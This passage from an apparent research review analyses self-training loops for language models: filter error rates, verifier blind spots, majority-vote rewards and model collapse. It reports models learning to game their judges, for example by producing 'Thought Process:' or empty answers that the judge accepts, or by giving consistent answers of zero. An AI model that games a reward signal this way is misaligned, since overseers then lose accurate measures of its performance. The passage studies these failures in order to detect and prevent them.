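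The filter's errors were concentrated in particular problems. Before any training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the original model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. On the 77 problems with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. An average over all problems would not have shown this contrast. A problem's score in this check had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its later share of false positives.

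Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the main model and classified 47.6% as genuinely wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others had failed because of time limits or problems with the new tests. The share classified as wrong was 68.8% in an earlier version of the review, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It also showed no growth in 800-step runs with the other two families, although one of those tests was too weak to rule out a modest rise. The many-round rule predicts this when a test suite always accepts both correct programs and certain wrong ones, because their ratio then stays the same. The convincing error in the invented example grew because the filter rejected 15% of correct answers but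 only 5% of convincing errors.

The wrong programs also had little in common that a model could learn to reproduce. On the problem with the most lasting errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Unlike a style that impresses a judge, a wrong program that passes three particular tests usually can't carry over from one prompt to another.

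The evidence of damage on similar problems is weaker. On 47 test problems with leaky original tests, the Qwen models trained with better tests were 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other problems. But Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and five problems account for 60% of it. In one of the other families, the difference was reversed.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

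In their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of filter errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Persistent errors that it can't trigger, such as those in the MBPP tests, lower accuracy gradually or have little effect.

Studies disagree about how much noisy data harms training because they tested different kinds of error. In a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the filter reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded that noisy data is destructive, but they had replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced the answers to 10% of questions and by 9.8 points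 when they replaced them all. A self-judging loop is closer to the second case, because its filter is likely to accept the mistakes its generator tends to make.

Models also learn to produce triggers that nobody planted. In one reviewed study, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another, training on mathematics collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known triggers reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented these collapses. But a new search found other triggers that the fine-tuned judge accepted up to 31% of the time.

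Some results don't fit this scheme. Random rewards, which have a net discrimination of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may have amplified habits that happened to help. In either case, a higher score doesn't prove that the filter was informative. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when the filter randomly reversed its verdicts on only 30% of questions, although the theory predicts slower learning.

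The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most used mathematics. Few measured how the filter's errors changed during training, although the many-round rule suggests that errors matter most then. For language models, the evidence therefore supports classifying errors by type more strongly than it supports any particular threshold for a tolerable error rate.

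### Convergence to the filter's own bias

The many-round rule treats answers as separate types. A related result covers models that estimate numbers. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse linear regression, where the aim is to recover a list of true coefficients θ*. The filter has its own approximate coefficients θc, and it accepts a generated example (x, y) if y is close enough to what θc predicts:

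|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r·‖x‖ + σc

A smaller r makes the filter stricter, and σc allows for ordinary noise. Each round generates new examples from the current estimate θk, filters them and fits the next estimate to those that remain. Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θk − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ·E‖θ0 − θc‖² + sampling noise

for some constant ρ between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the sampling noise disappears and the estimate converges to θc. It reaches the true coefficients only if the filter was already centred on them.

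The model's estimate can improve at first and then get worse. Suppose the true value is 10, the filter is centred on 11, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the distance to 11. The estimates are then 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, so the error falls from 2 to 0.5 and 0.25, then rises to 0.63 and 0.81 and approaches 1. The final error is still smaller than the initial one, so a developer who compares only the first and last models could easily miss the reversal. A filter centred on 13 would eventually leave the model worse than it started.

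In another experiment, the loop used an image generator trained on only 500 real images of digits. The filter was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and it kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic. Over 40 rounds, the best score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.17. The same kind of generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. With filters trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued earlier or declined.

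These filters contained information that the generator lacked, since the strongest had been trained on all 60,000 images, and this is how the loop could improve on 500 images. When a model judges its own answers, θc has no such outside source. The proof covers only linear regression, and language models have no single list of true coefficients to recover. But both this theorem and the many-round rule imply that as training continues, the result depends more on the filter and less on the original data.

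### Noise goes first, then signal

Repeated self-training affects a model even without a filter. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies regression with more input features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy data, and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on new inputs, with no selection and no added noise. The examples are too few to determine all the coefficients, so each model recovers only part of the previous one.

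What it fails to recover includes both noise and signal. In their simplest case, the inputs vary s times as much in the direction of the signal as in any other. The error from lost signal after t rounds is

B(t) = r²·s·( 1 − ( s/(s + τ) )^(t+1) )²

where r² is the strength of the signal and τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. This error grows with t. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + τ per round while it is large. With twice as many features as examples (τ = 1), s = 25, r² = 1 and a noise variance of 10, their formulas give the following values.

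| Rounds | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 10.04 | 10.07 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.56 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.05 | 3.12 |

The best time to stop is after round five. Performance can rise and then fall without a filter bias, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the cause. For example, the Llama-3 and Zephyr loops that peaked after two rounds could have suffered from filter bias, another problem, or both.

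A larger s protects the signal, so prominent patterns in the data survive many rounds, while faint ones disappear early. If something similar happens in language models, rare skills would fade before common ones, as rhyme may have done in Llama 2-Chat. This is only an analogy, because the theory includes neither language nor a filter. The theory also predicts no change when there are at least as many examples as features, because each model then recovers its predecessor exactly.

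### How strict the filter should be

A stricter filter removes more wrong answers but leaves less to train on. Yi and colleagues divide the error after one round into random variation in the generated data, variation inherited from the starting model, and the filter's bias. More accepted examples reduce the first and filtering reduces the second, but neither removes the bias. Over many rounds, the filter's strictness changes how fast the estimate approaches θc, but not its final value.

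The many-round rule gives a similar result for a stricter filter. If an answer must pass two independent checks with the same acceptance rates as before, each rate is squared, so one strict round has the same effect as two ordinary rounds. In the invented example, accuracy reaches 0.90 in one round, and the filter keeps 48% of answers instead of 59%. Beyond a certain point, a stricter filter discards good data and makes the remaining data worse. Requiring five passes keeps only 30% of answers and lowers accuracy to 0.87, because the convincing error passes more often than correct answers do.

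In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on its own preference labels. They took a majority vote over several predictions for each pair of answers, then discarded pairs on which the model's confidence was below a threshold. Neither step removes a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently. The full procedure, which included three rounds that each started with 500,000 unlabelled examples, produced an 8-billion-parameter model with 85.7% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a similar model trained only on the labelled data. The procedure also added written explanations, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points in mathematics but by only 1.2 in chat.

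On the logic puzzles, raising the threshold above 0.6 made the labels more accurate without improving the trained model. An alternative is to keep the doubtful answers and give them less weight. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was right about only 25 to 39% of the answers it accepted. Weighting a majority vote by its verdicts beat the ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding answers based on the same verdicts made the results worse.

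## A training loop whose own metrics hid its decline

In the invented example of the many-round rule, a filter accepted more and more answers while accuracy fell. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju measured a similar mismatch with real language models in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. Throughout training, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong according to the model that checked them, but between 14% and 32% were wrong according to an answer key that the checker never saw. The model being trained also got worse, though probably not because of the checker's blind spot.

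### Hiding the answer key from the checker

The loop builds on a cascade, which saves money by having a cheap model (the student) answer every question and a stronger model check the answers. When the checker rejects an answer, a strong model called the teacher writes a replacement. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the student on these replacements, hoping it will need fewer in future.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate any wrong answer that the filter accepts. In this loop, an accepted wrong answer goes to the user and stays out of the training data, so the student doesn't learn the mistake but isn't corrected either.

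In ordinary use, nobody would know how many such answers there are, so Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. The checker was given each problem and the student's worked solution, but not the known answer, which they used only to count errors afterwards. They kept the checker's model, prompt and settings fixed, so any change over the rounds had to come from the student or the teacher. In the main runs, they retrained the student from its original parameters every round, on all the corrections so far. They also ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy of the student as a frozen control.

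### Better students make more convincing mistakes

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker on GSM8K, the blind-spot rate (the checker's false-positive rate on the student's own mistakes) was 0.12 for a 0.5B-parameter Qwen2.5 student (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) and 0.55 for a 14B one (0.44 to 0.66). The rates for the 7B, 14B and 32B students were too close to tell apart. These measurements involved no training.

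The scoring may have inflated the rates for the larger students. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the 32B model an accuracy of 95.9% on GSM8K, or about 12 wrong answers in 300, but Rajput and colleagues counted 67. They scored GSM8K by exact match, which can mark a right answer as wrong because of its format. If the checker accepts such an answer, it is wrongly counted as missing an error. Formatting can't easily explain all of the roughly 55 extra wrong answers, though. If 55 were actually right and the checker accepted 95% of them, the blind-spot rate would be at least 0.78, above the measured range of roughly 0.35 to 0.65. Different prompts or truncated solutions could account for the rest.

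Answer keys also contain mistakes, which matter most for strong models because those models make few of their own. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-labelled parts of fifteen older benchmarks and found that on most, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the blind spot grows. In the study, 15 models judged one another's answers. A rule-based checker determined which answers were correct, with a model judge added to catch right answers the checker had missed. To compare generators fairly, the study measured error detection on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B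 belong to the same model family, which may exaggerate the contrast, but nearly every judge showed the same trend, which also appeared in knowledge questions and verbal reasoning.

They suggest this is because weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. In their samples, surface-level errors such as self-contradiction became rarer as generators improved.

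A blind spot can also arise because the generator and its judge make the same mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard the errors were to spot. This tendency can't explain the results with GPT-4o-mini, because none of the students was a copy of the checker.

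*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, but the two findings can both be true because they concern different rates. In that paper, programs from weaker models that passed a basic test suite failed a more thorough one more often. That result concerns the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while the blind-spot rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose a weak student is wrong 50% of the time with a blind-spot rate of 0.12, a strong one is wrong 10% of the time with a rate of 0.55, and the checker accepts every right answer. Then 11% of the weak student's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 6% of the strong student's.

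The evidence is mixed on whether the blind spot grows as a single model trains, which a comparison between models doesn't show. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The share of false positives under the leaky MBPP tests did not grow either.

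Newer models have a related weakness when they choose among their own answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* sampled eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one for only 41.9%. The gap between these two rates was larger for the stronger of the two generators tested.

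### What a stronger checker costs

On the harder MATH problems, Rajput and colleagues kept the 7B student and changed the checker. The blind-spot rate was 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini and between 0.05 and 0.09 with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong. They conclude that a strong checker cancels the cascade's intended cost savings, because the teacher must answer nearly half of the questions.

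The figures support the milder conclusion that most of the rejections came from the student's mistakes rather than from excessive strictness. Even a perfect checker would have rejected 39% of the answers. If GPT-4.1 caught 95% of these wrong answers, they made up 37 of the 46 points. The other 9 points were right answers, so it rejected about 15% of the right answers. With a true-positive rate of about 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, GPT-4.1 would be a very good training filter.

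A developer may also be able to use the strong checker selectively. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a weak check accepts outputs that score above one threshold and rejects those that score below another, and a strong check decides the rest. In experiments on mathematics and sequential decisions, this was about as reliable as using the strong check every time, with significantly fewer strong checks. It depends on the weak check's errors falling between the thresholds, so a mistake that scores above the upper one would still get through.

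### The error that the checker reported

Rajput and colleagues then trained the 7B student on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The error estimated by the checker stayed near 3% in every round. The true error of the delivered answers started at 14% and reached 32%, while the frozen control stayed near 13%.

The estimate is low because of how it is calculated. The developer reruns the checker on the answers that users receive and counts the rejections. Because the checker's settings are fixed and the system stores its verdicts, every student answer that passed once passes again. Only the teacher's replacements can fail, so the 3% figure measures almost nothing about the student. A majority vote has the same weakness, since its results can appear to improve while its model collapses.

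The checker's rejection rate might reveal the decline, so the claim that no measurement made through the checker can do so is too strong. Suppose the student is wrong on 28% of problems, the checker accepts half of its wrong answers, and the teacher makes no mistakes. Users then see an error rate of 14%, and the checker rejects at least 14% of answers. If the checker still accepted half of the wrong answers, the error rate users see could reach 32% only if the student were wrong on 64% of problems, and rejections would rise to at least 32%. The developer would notice the rise, but without an answer key couldn't tell whether the student had got worse or the questions had become harder. Rejections could stay flat only if the checker also began accepting a larger share of wrong answers.

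Exact matching may also overstate the true error. It marked 13% of the answers shown to users of the untrained cascade as wrong, yet Qwen's own report gives the 7B student an error rate of 8.4% with no checker. Training on the teacher's solutions can change how the student writes its final answer. If the matching program then fails to recognise a right answer that the checker accepts, the measured gap widens even though the student has made no new mistake. Reading a sample of accepted answers that the program marked wrong would show how often this happened.

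### Why the student got worse

The gap between estimated and true error was measured directly, subject to these doubts about scoring, and it existed before training. It doesn't explain why the student declined. The student missed some useful corrections because of the blind spot, but the blind spot did not put the accepted mistakes into the training data.

Rajput and colleagues blame the corrections for the decline. The student trained only on problems it had failed, using solutions written in another model's style. In the worst runs, its output format broke down until its measured error approached 100%. Students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both declined, as did students trained on corrections from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B is from the student's own family, so style differences between families can't be the only cause. All the runs trained on the hardest problems.

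Other work makes this explanation plausible. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier and shows that training on correct examples can damage earlier predictions, because fitting the style of the new examples also shifts the boundary between right and wrong classes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that language models forget less when they train on their own outputs than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues' model likewise lost accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning on mathematics solutions from an outside dataset.

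One could test whether the blind spot contributed by using the answer key to choose which answers to correct, while keeping the teacher and the training method the same. If the student declined just as much, the blind spot would not be the cause. Rajput and colleagues ran this comparison only in a simulation.

The training results also come from one random seed per setting, so the path from 14% to 32% could differ in another run. The student models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the corrections might do less harm to larger or newer ones. No one seems to have published a replication of the training loop. But similar gaps have appeared in other kinds of training. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which a fine-tuned judge's reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 450, and another in which a rule-based logic checker's reward did so at about step 250.

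### The predicted error floor

What would happen if the corrections did improve the student? Let q be the student's error rate and β the blind-spot rate. Its wrong answers fall into a detected share, d = q·(1 − β), and an accepted share, b = q·β. If the teacher is always right, b is the error rate that users see. Rajput and colleagues model one round of training as

d(t+1) = (1 − c)·d(t)

b(t+1) = b(t) − γ·( d(t) − d(t+1) ) + α·b(t)

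Here c is the fraction of detected errors that a round of training removes. The constant γ is how much the accepted share falls for each unit of detected error removed, since a student that learns from one correction may also stop making related mistakes. The constant α is zero if the loop trains only on corrections, and positive if it also trains on accepted answers, which teaches the student some of its own mistakes.

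With α = 0, the detected share shrinks from d(0) to zero over many rounds, and the accepted share ends at

b(∞) = q(0)·β(0) − γ·d(0)

If no improvement carries over to the undetected mistakes (γ = 0), the error rate levels off at q(0)·β(0), the initial error rate times the initial blind-spot rate. Users already see this error rate before training begins, so the loop would reduce the number of replacements without making the delivered answers more accurate. The equations assume that the checker keeps missing the same kinds of mistakes, which is doubtful if better students make more convincing ones.

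The loops with real models couldn't test this prediction because the student never improved. The simulation used a small classifier with ten possible labels and a checker that accepted everything in a fixed 70% of cases. The teacher always gave the right label. The table shows percentages after eight rounds, averaged over 20 seeds. The student's initial error rate was 43.8% and the initial blind-spot rate was 0.764, which gives a predicted floor of 33.4%.

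| Training | Student's error | Error users see | Error estimated by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 33.4 | 4.8 |
| Corrections only | 30.4 | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| Corrections and accepted answers | 35.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| Corrections only, perfect checker | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training on corrections lowered the error rate below the predicted floor because much of the learning carried over to mistakes the checker had missed. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.83 in the equations. The product q(0)·β(0) is therefore better read as a rough upper limit for this loop.

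Adding the accepted answers to the training data made the result 4.7 points worse. In the first round, at least 37% of those answers were wrong. The student still improved, and the error rate did not rise above the predicted floor, although Rajput and colleagues had thought it might. With a perfect checker, the student's own error was only 2.1 points lower than with the faulty one. In this simulation, the blind spot caused harm mostly by letting wrong answers reach users, rather than by limiting the student's learning.

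The remaining error is unsurprising because the simulation never lets the student train on cases from the blind region. Its size depends on the artificial task, as do the effects of the remedies tested. Using four checkers with independent blind regions, and accepting only answers that all four passed, cut the error users saw from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth and training on the errors found cut it only to 22%, because most of the answers checked were right or came from regions where the checker already worked well. Real checkers are unlikely to be as independent as the four in the simulation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier models overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

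## A problem-by-problem audit of training on majority votes

A majority vote needs no checker, only more samples from the model, but it sometimes picks a wrong answer. If filter quality limits what a self-improvement loop can achieve, replacing the vote with an answer key should help. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Phantom Gains* and found no clear difference on competition problems. With either filter, the model's average accuracy rose, but it stopped solving about a hundred problems that it had solved before.

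### How a vote filters answers

The model answers a question N times, and a program extracts the final answers ŷ₁ to ŷ_N. The most common one, y, becomes the label, and the filter accepts every answer that matches it:

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

When the majority vote on a question is right, this filter has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0. When the vote is wrong, the filter rejects every correct answer and accepts the most common wrong one.

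More votes remove only part of the error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the bad luck of a small sample from a wrong answer that the model really does prefer. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single sample is correct. The chance that a vote of m samples misses the model's preferred answer is then at most

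e^( −2m·(ρ − 1/2)² )

When ρ is 0.6, this limit is 13% for 101 votes and below 0.01% for 501. When ρ is 0.4, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right, so extra votes make a wrong label more likely. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers to determine the label and trained on 32 of them. Training made answers that matched the label more likely and the rest less likely. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trained on the test questions, without the correct answers.

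The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, even though the model had trained on those questions. The average over four tests still rose by 23.8 points. On MATH-500, training with the correct answers did only slightly better than training with votes.

Part of these gains may have come from shorter answers. For a smaller model in the same family, answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original answers had probably been cut off.

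Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority vote initially gave the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the label is wrong but the wrong answers are scattered, most of them still differ from the label, so the filter correctly rejects them.

This doesn't explain the gains by itself, because a filter can assign mostly correct rewards and still favour a mistake. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share one mistake, 4 are correct and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. The vote gives the right reward to those 50 answers, 78% of the total. But it accepts none of the correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones, so its net discrimination is −0.17. Training on this question alone would teach the model the shared mistake, so any benefit has to come from other questions.

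Longer training can also teach a model to give answers that agree with each other but ignore the problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes runs in which the vote-based reward jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 846 steps correctly calculated the mass of sucrose in a chemistry problem as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel. All of its samples agreed, so it received the full reward.

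### Three sources of training data

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, using 256 new mathematics problems in each. They compared three ways of getting the training solutions:

- Majority vote: the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and one that matched the vote went into the training set.
- Answer key: the model wrote four solutions, and one with the correct answer went in, as in STaR.
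- Teacher: a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the solutions, and the same answer key filtered them.

All three versions used ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted solutions, whereas TTRL also pushes the model away from rejected ones. The training problems did not overlap with the test problems.

The vote and the teacher each supplied about 250 solutions per round. The answer key supplied 205 to 220, because it left out problems that the model never solved. In the first vote-trained run, 78 to 81% of the labels were correct, so each round included about 195 correct solutions, nearly as many as the answer key supplied, and about 50 wrong ones. Comparing the vote with the answer key therefore mostly tests whether the 50 wrong solutions do harm.

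The comparison with the teacher tests the effect of who writes the solutions, because the teacher's solutions passed through the same filter as the model's own. Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as varying only the filter, but that is true only of the comparison between the vote and the answer key.

### Results on competition problems

The main test used 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, with 128 answers sampled per problem before and after training. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column counts the problems on which the trained model did significantly better, out of 22 that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

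| Training data | Run | Before | After | Change in points | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 18.0 | 21.3 | +3.3 | 2 |
| | 2 | 17.8 | 16.3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| | 3 | 17.9 | 18.6 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Answer key | 1 | 17.7 | 19.5 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Teacher | 1 | 18.0 | 31.0 | +13.0 | 10 |
| | 2 | 17.7 | 32.4 | +14.7 | 11 |
| | 3 | 17.7 | 33.5 | +15.8 | 8 |

The result with the answer key falls inside the range of the three vote-trained runs. The teacher's advantage is many times larger than any difference between the filters, and it appeared in every run.

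Xu and colleagues found that the teacher's larger overall gain, which would also help with hard problems, could not explain the last column. On the rarely solved problems, training on the teacher's solutions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a further factor of about 6.7, beyond its effect elsewhere. The corresponding factor for the vote was about 1.2, which is indistinguishable from no additional effect.

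The evidence is weaker for problems that the untrained model never solved, because there were only ten. Together, the teacher-trained runs improved on five of them, and the runs trained on the model's own solutions, with either filter, improved on two. That difference could easily be due to chance.

These results fit the sharpening account, in which self-training makes a model more reliable at producing outputs it could already produce sometimes. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that transform strings of text. The self-trained model did better than the original when both had a few attempts per task, but worse when both had many.

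### Problems gained and problems lost

Xu and colleagues also counted how many problems each model gained and lost. They treated a problem as solved if the model answered it correctly in at least half of its samples before training. To change status later, it had to rise to at least 59% or fall below 41%. They summarise the changes in the corruption-to-learning ratio:

CLR = (problems solved before but not after) / (problems solved after but not before)

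A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more problems than it gained.

Some problems will seem to change status even if the model doesn't change, because 128 samples give only an estimate. To measure this noise, Xu and colleagues repeatedly evaluated the untrained model and computed the same statistics as if it had been trained. Any gain or loss in this frozen control is measurement error.

The audit tested for regressions on 1,163 borderline problems, chosen from a larger set because the model had solved each one in roughly a quarter to three quarters of early attempts.

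| Training data | Gained | Lost | CLR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen control) | 10 | 8 | | |
| Answer key | 149 | 106 | 0.71 | 55.0 → 60.6 |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 0.61 | 55.0 → 59.0 |

Training with a correct answer key therefore raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped solving about 15% of the borderline problems it had been solving. Most of these losses were large drops in success rate, not small movements across the threshold. More than half of the losses under each filter exceeded 23.4 percentage points, and no problem's success rate moved by more than that in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

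One problem asks for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in the binary form of 199, which is 11000111. The original model answered correctly in 104 of 128 samples, but after training on votes it did so in only 8. It still converted the number correctly, but usually counted six ones instead of five. A new majority vote on this problem would pick the wrong label. On another problem, the original model usually added 239, 174 and 83 marbles and got 500. After training with the answer key, it found the correct total, 496, and solved the problem in all 128 samples instead of 24.

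These counts exaggerate what a typical test would show, because borderline problems are the most likely to change. On 200 problems from MATH-500, answer-key training gained two and lost one, and vote training gained three and lost two. These changes are barely distinguishable from those in the frozen control.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found much larger regressions under TTRL. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8% of problems and newly learned 0.2%, although its average accuracy rose. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. In the weaker Llama model, correct answers won many early votes, but once a wrong answer started winning, the correct one rarely won again.

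Xu and colleagues suggest that training on majority votes destroys skills only where the votes are often wrong and the model has existing skills to lose. They had originally predicted more losses where the votes were less accurate, and tested this by training the model on majority votes for the AIME problems themselves. Only 26 to 30% of those labels were right, but the model lost none of the problems it had been solving, though there were only eight of them.

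### Seven measurement failures

The frozen control and repeated runs exposed seven mistakes, each of which would have produced a false finding in this study.

Many evaluations judge a problem by one answer before training and one after, always taking the most likely next token. When the untrained model was compared with itself this way, it lost nine MATH-500 problems and gained six, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5. The same prompt for a geometry problem led once to the correct answer, 180 degrees, and once to 120. This happens mainly because servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The answers then diverge. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. With 128 samples per problem, the untrained model lost one problem and gained none.

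A single success is also poor evidence that training has made a problem solvable. A common rule counts a problem as newly reachable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. When Xu and colleagues applied this rule to two evaluations of the same untrained model, 7 of 25 AIME problems counted as newly reachable. On one of the seven, the model kept dividing by 32,767 instead of 32,768, and avoided the mistake in only one of 128 samples.

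Requiring two successes ruled out all seven problems, since none had more than one, but this was only one measurement of the noise. The study contained 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which make 110 ordered pairs. Across all of these pairs, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of such problems as newly reachable, compared with 4.8% after vote training on the AIME problems. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the rule and compared each trained model with all 1,408 attempts combined, as in the last column of the AIME table. With this test, the untrained model showed no improvements in any of 11 checks.

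A limit on answer length made the teacher look harmful. On the borderline problems, the model trained on the teacher's solutions lost 177 problems and gained 161, the worst ratio of the three. It picked up the teacher's wordy style, and after one round 65.3% of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit, up from 16.5%. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That rise probably overstates the improvement, because answers to easier problems are more likely to finish, but it rules out a simple loss of skill.

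Two of the mistakes come from small samples. A pilot with 112 borderline problems produced only 24 gains and losses, but a reliable comparison of the two self-training methods needed about 249 for each. A safety test with ten harmful requests suggested that training with the answer key had made the model refuse 10 points less often. Three repeats with 50 requests gave drops of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points. For the vote-trained model, the repeats gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so even a statistically significant result did not replicate. The data rule out only changes larger than about 11 points.

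The last mistake is relying on one training run. Xu and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds and compared all the runs on the same 175 borderline problems.

| Training data | Run | Gained | Lost | CLR | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 | +5.6 |
| | 2 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 | +5.6 |
| | 3 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 | +6.9 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | +4.0 |
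| | 2 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 | −2.8 |
| | 3 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 | −1.0 |

The accuracy figures for the first run of each method cover all 1,163 problems. From those runs alone, training on the vote would seem slightly less destructive than training on the answer key. In the other two runs, the vote-trained model lost more problems than it gained.

### A vote that improved before a collapse

To get closer to TTRL, Xu and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning with the vote as the reward. This worked on the borderline problems, with 19 gained and 9 lost out of 175. On the harder training problems used for AIME, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. The runs used the same problems in the same order, and the first votes were 77.0 to 77.9% correct in each, but they collapsed after one, two and three rounds respectively.

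In the two-round run, the voting statistics looked better just before the end. The table gives percentages, with each row showing the votes used in a round and the model trained on them.

| Round | Votes that were correct | Samples agreeing with the vote | AIME accuracy afterwards | Answers cut off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 77.9 | 78 | 29.5 | 47.1 |
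| 2 | 85.1 | 86 | 9.0 | 95.6 |

Agreement among the votes rose, and so did the accuracy of the labels, which a developer could check only with an answer key. Neither increase indicated what the next update would do. The gain in vote accuracy was real, since the second set of votes came from the model after round one, whose AIME accuracy had risen by 11 points. But unfinished answers have no final answer to count, so they can't lower the vote's accuracy. The useful warning was a tenfold increase in the share of answers cut off.

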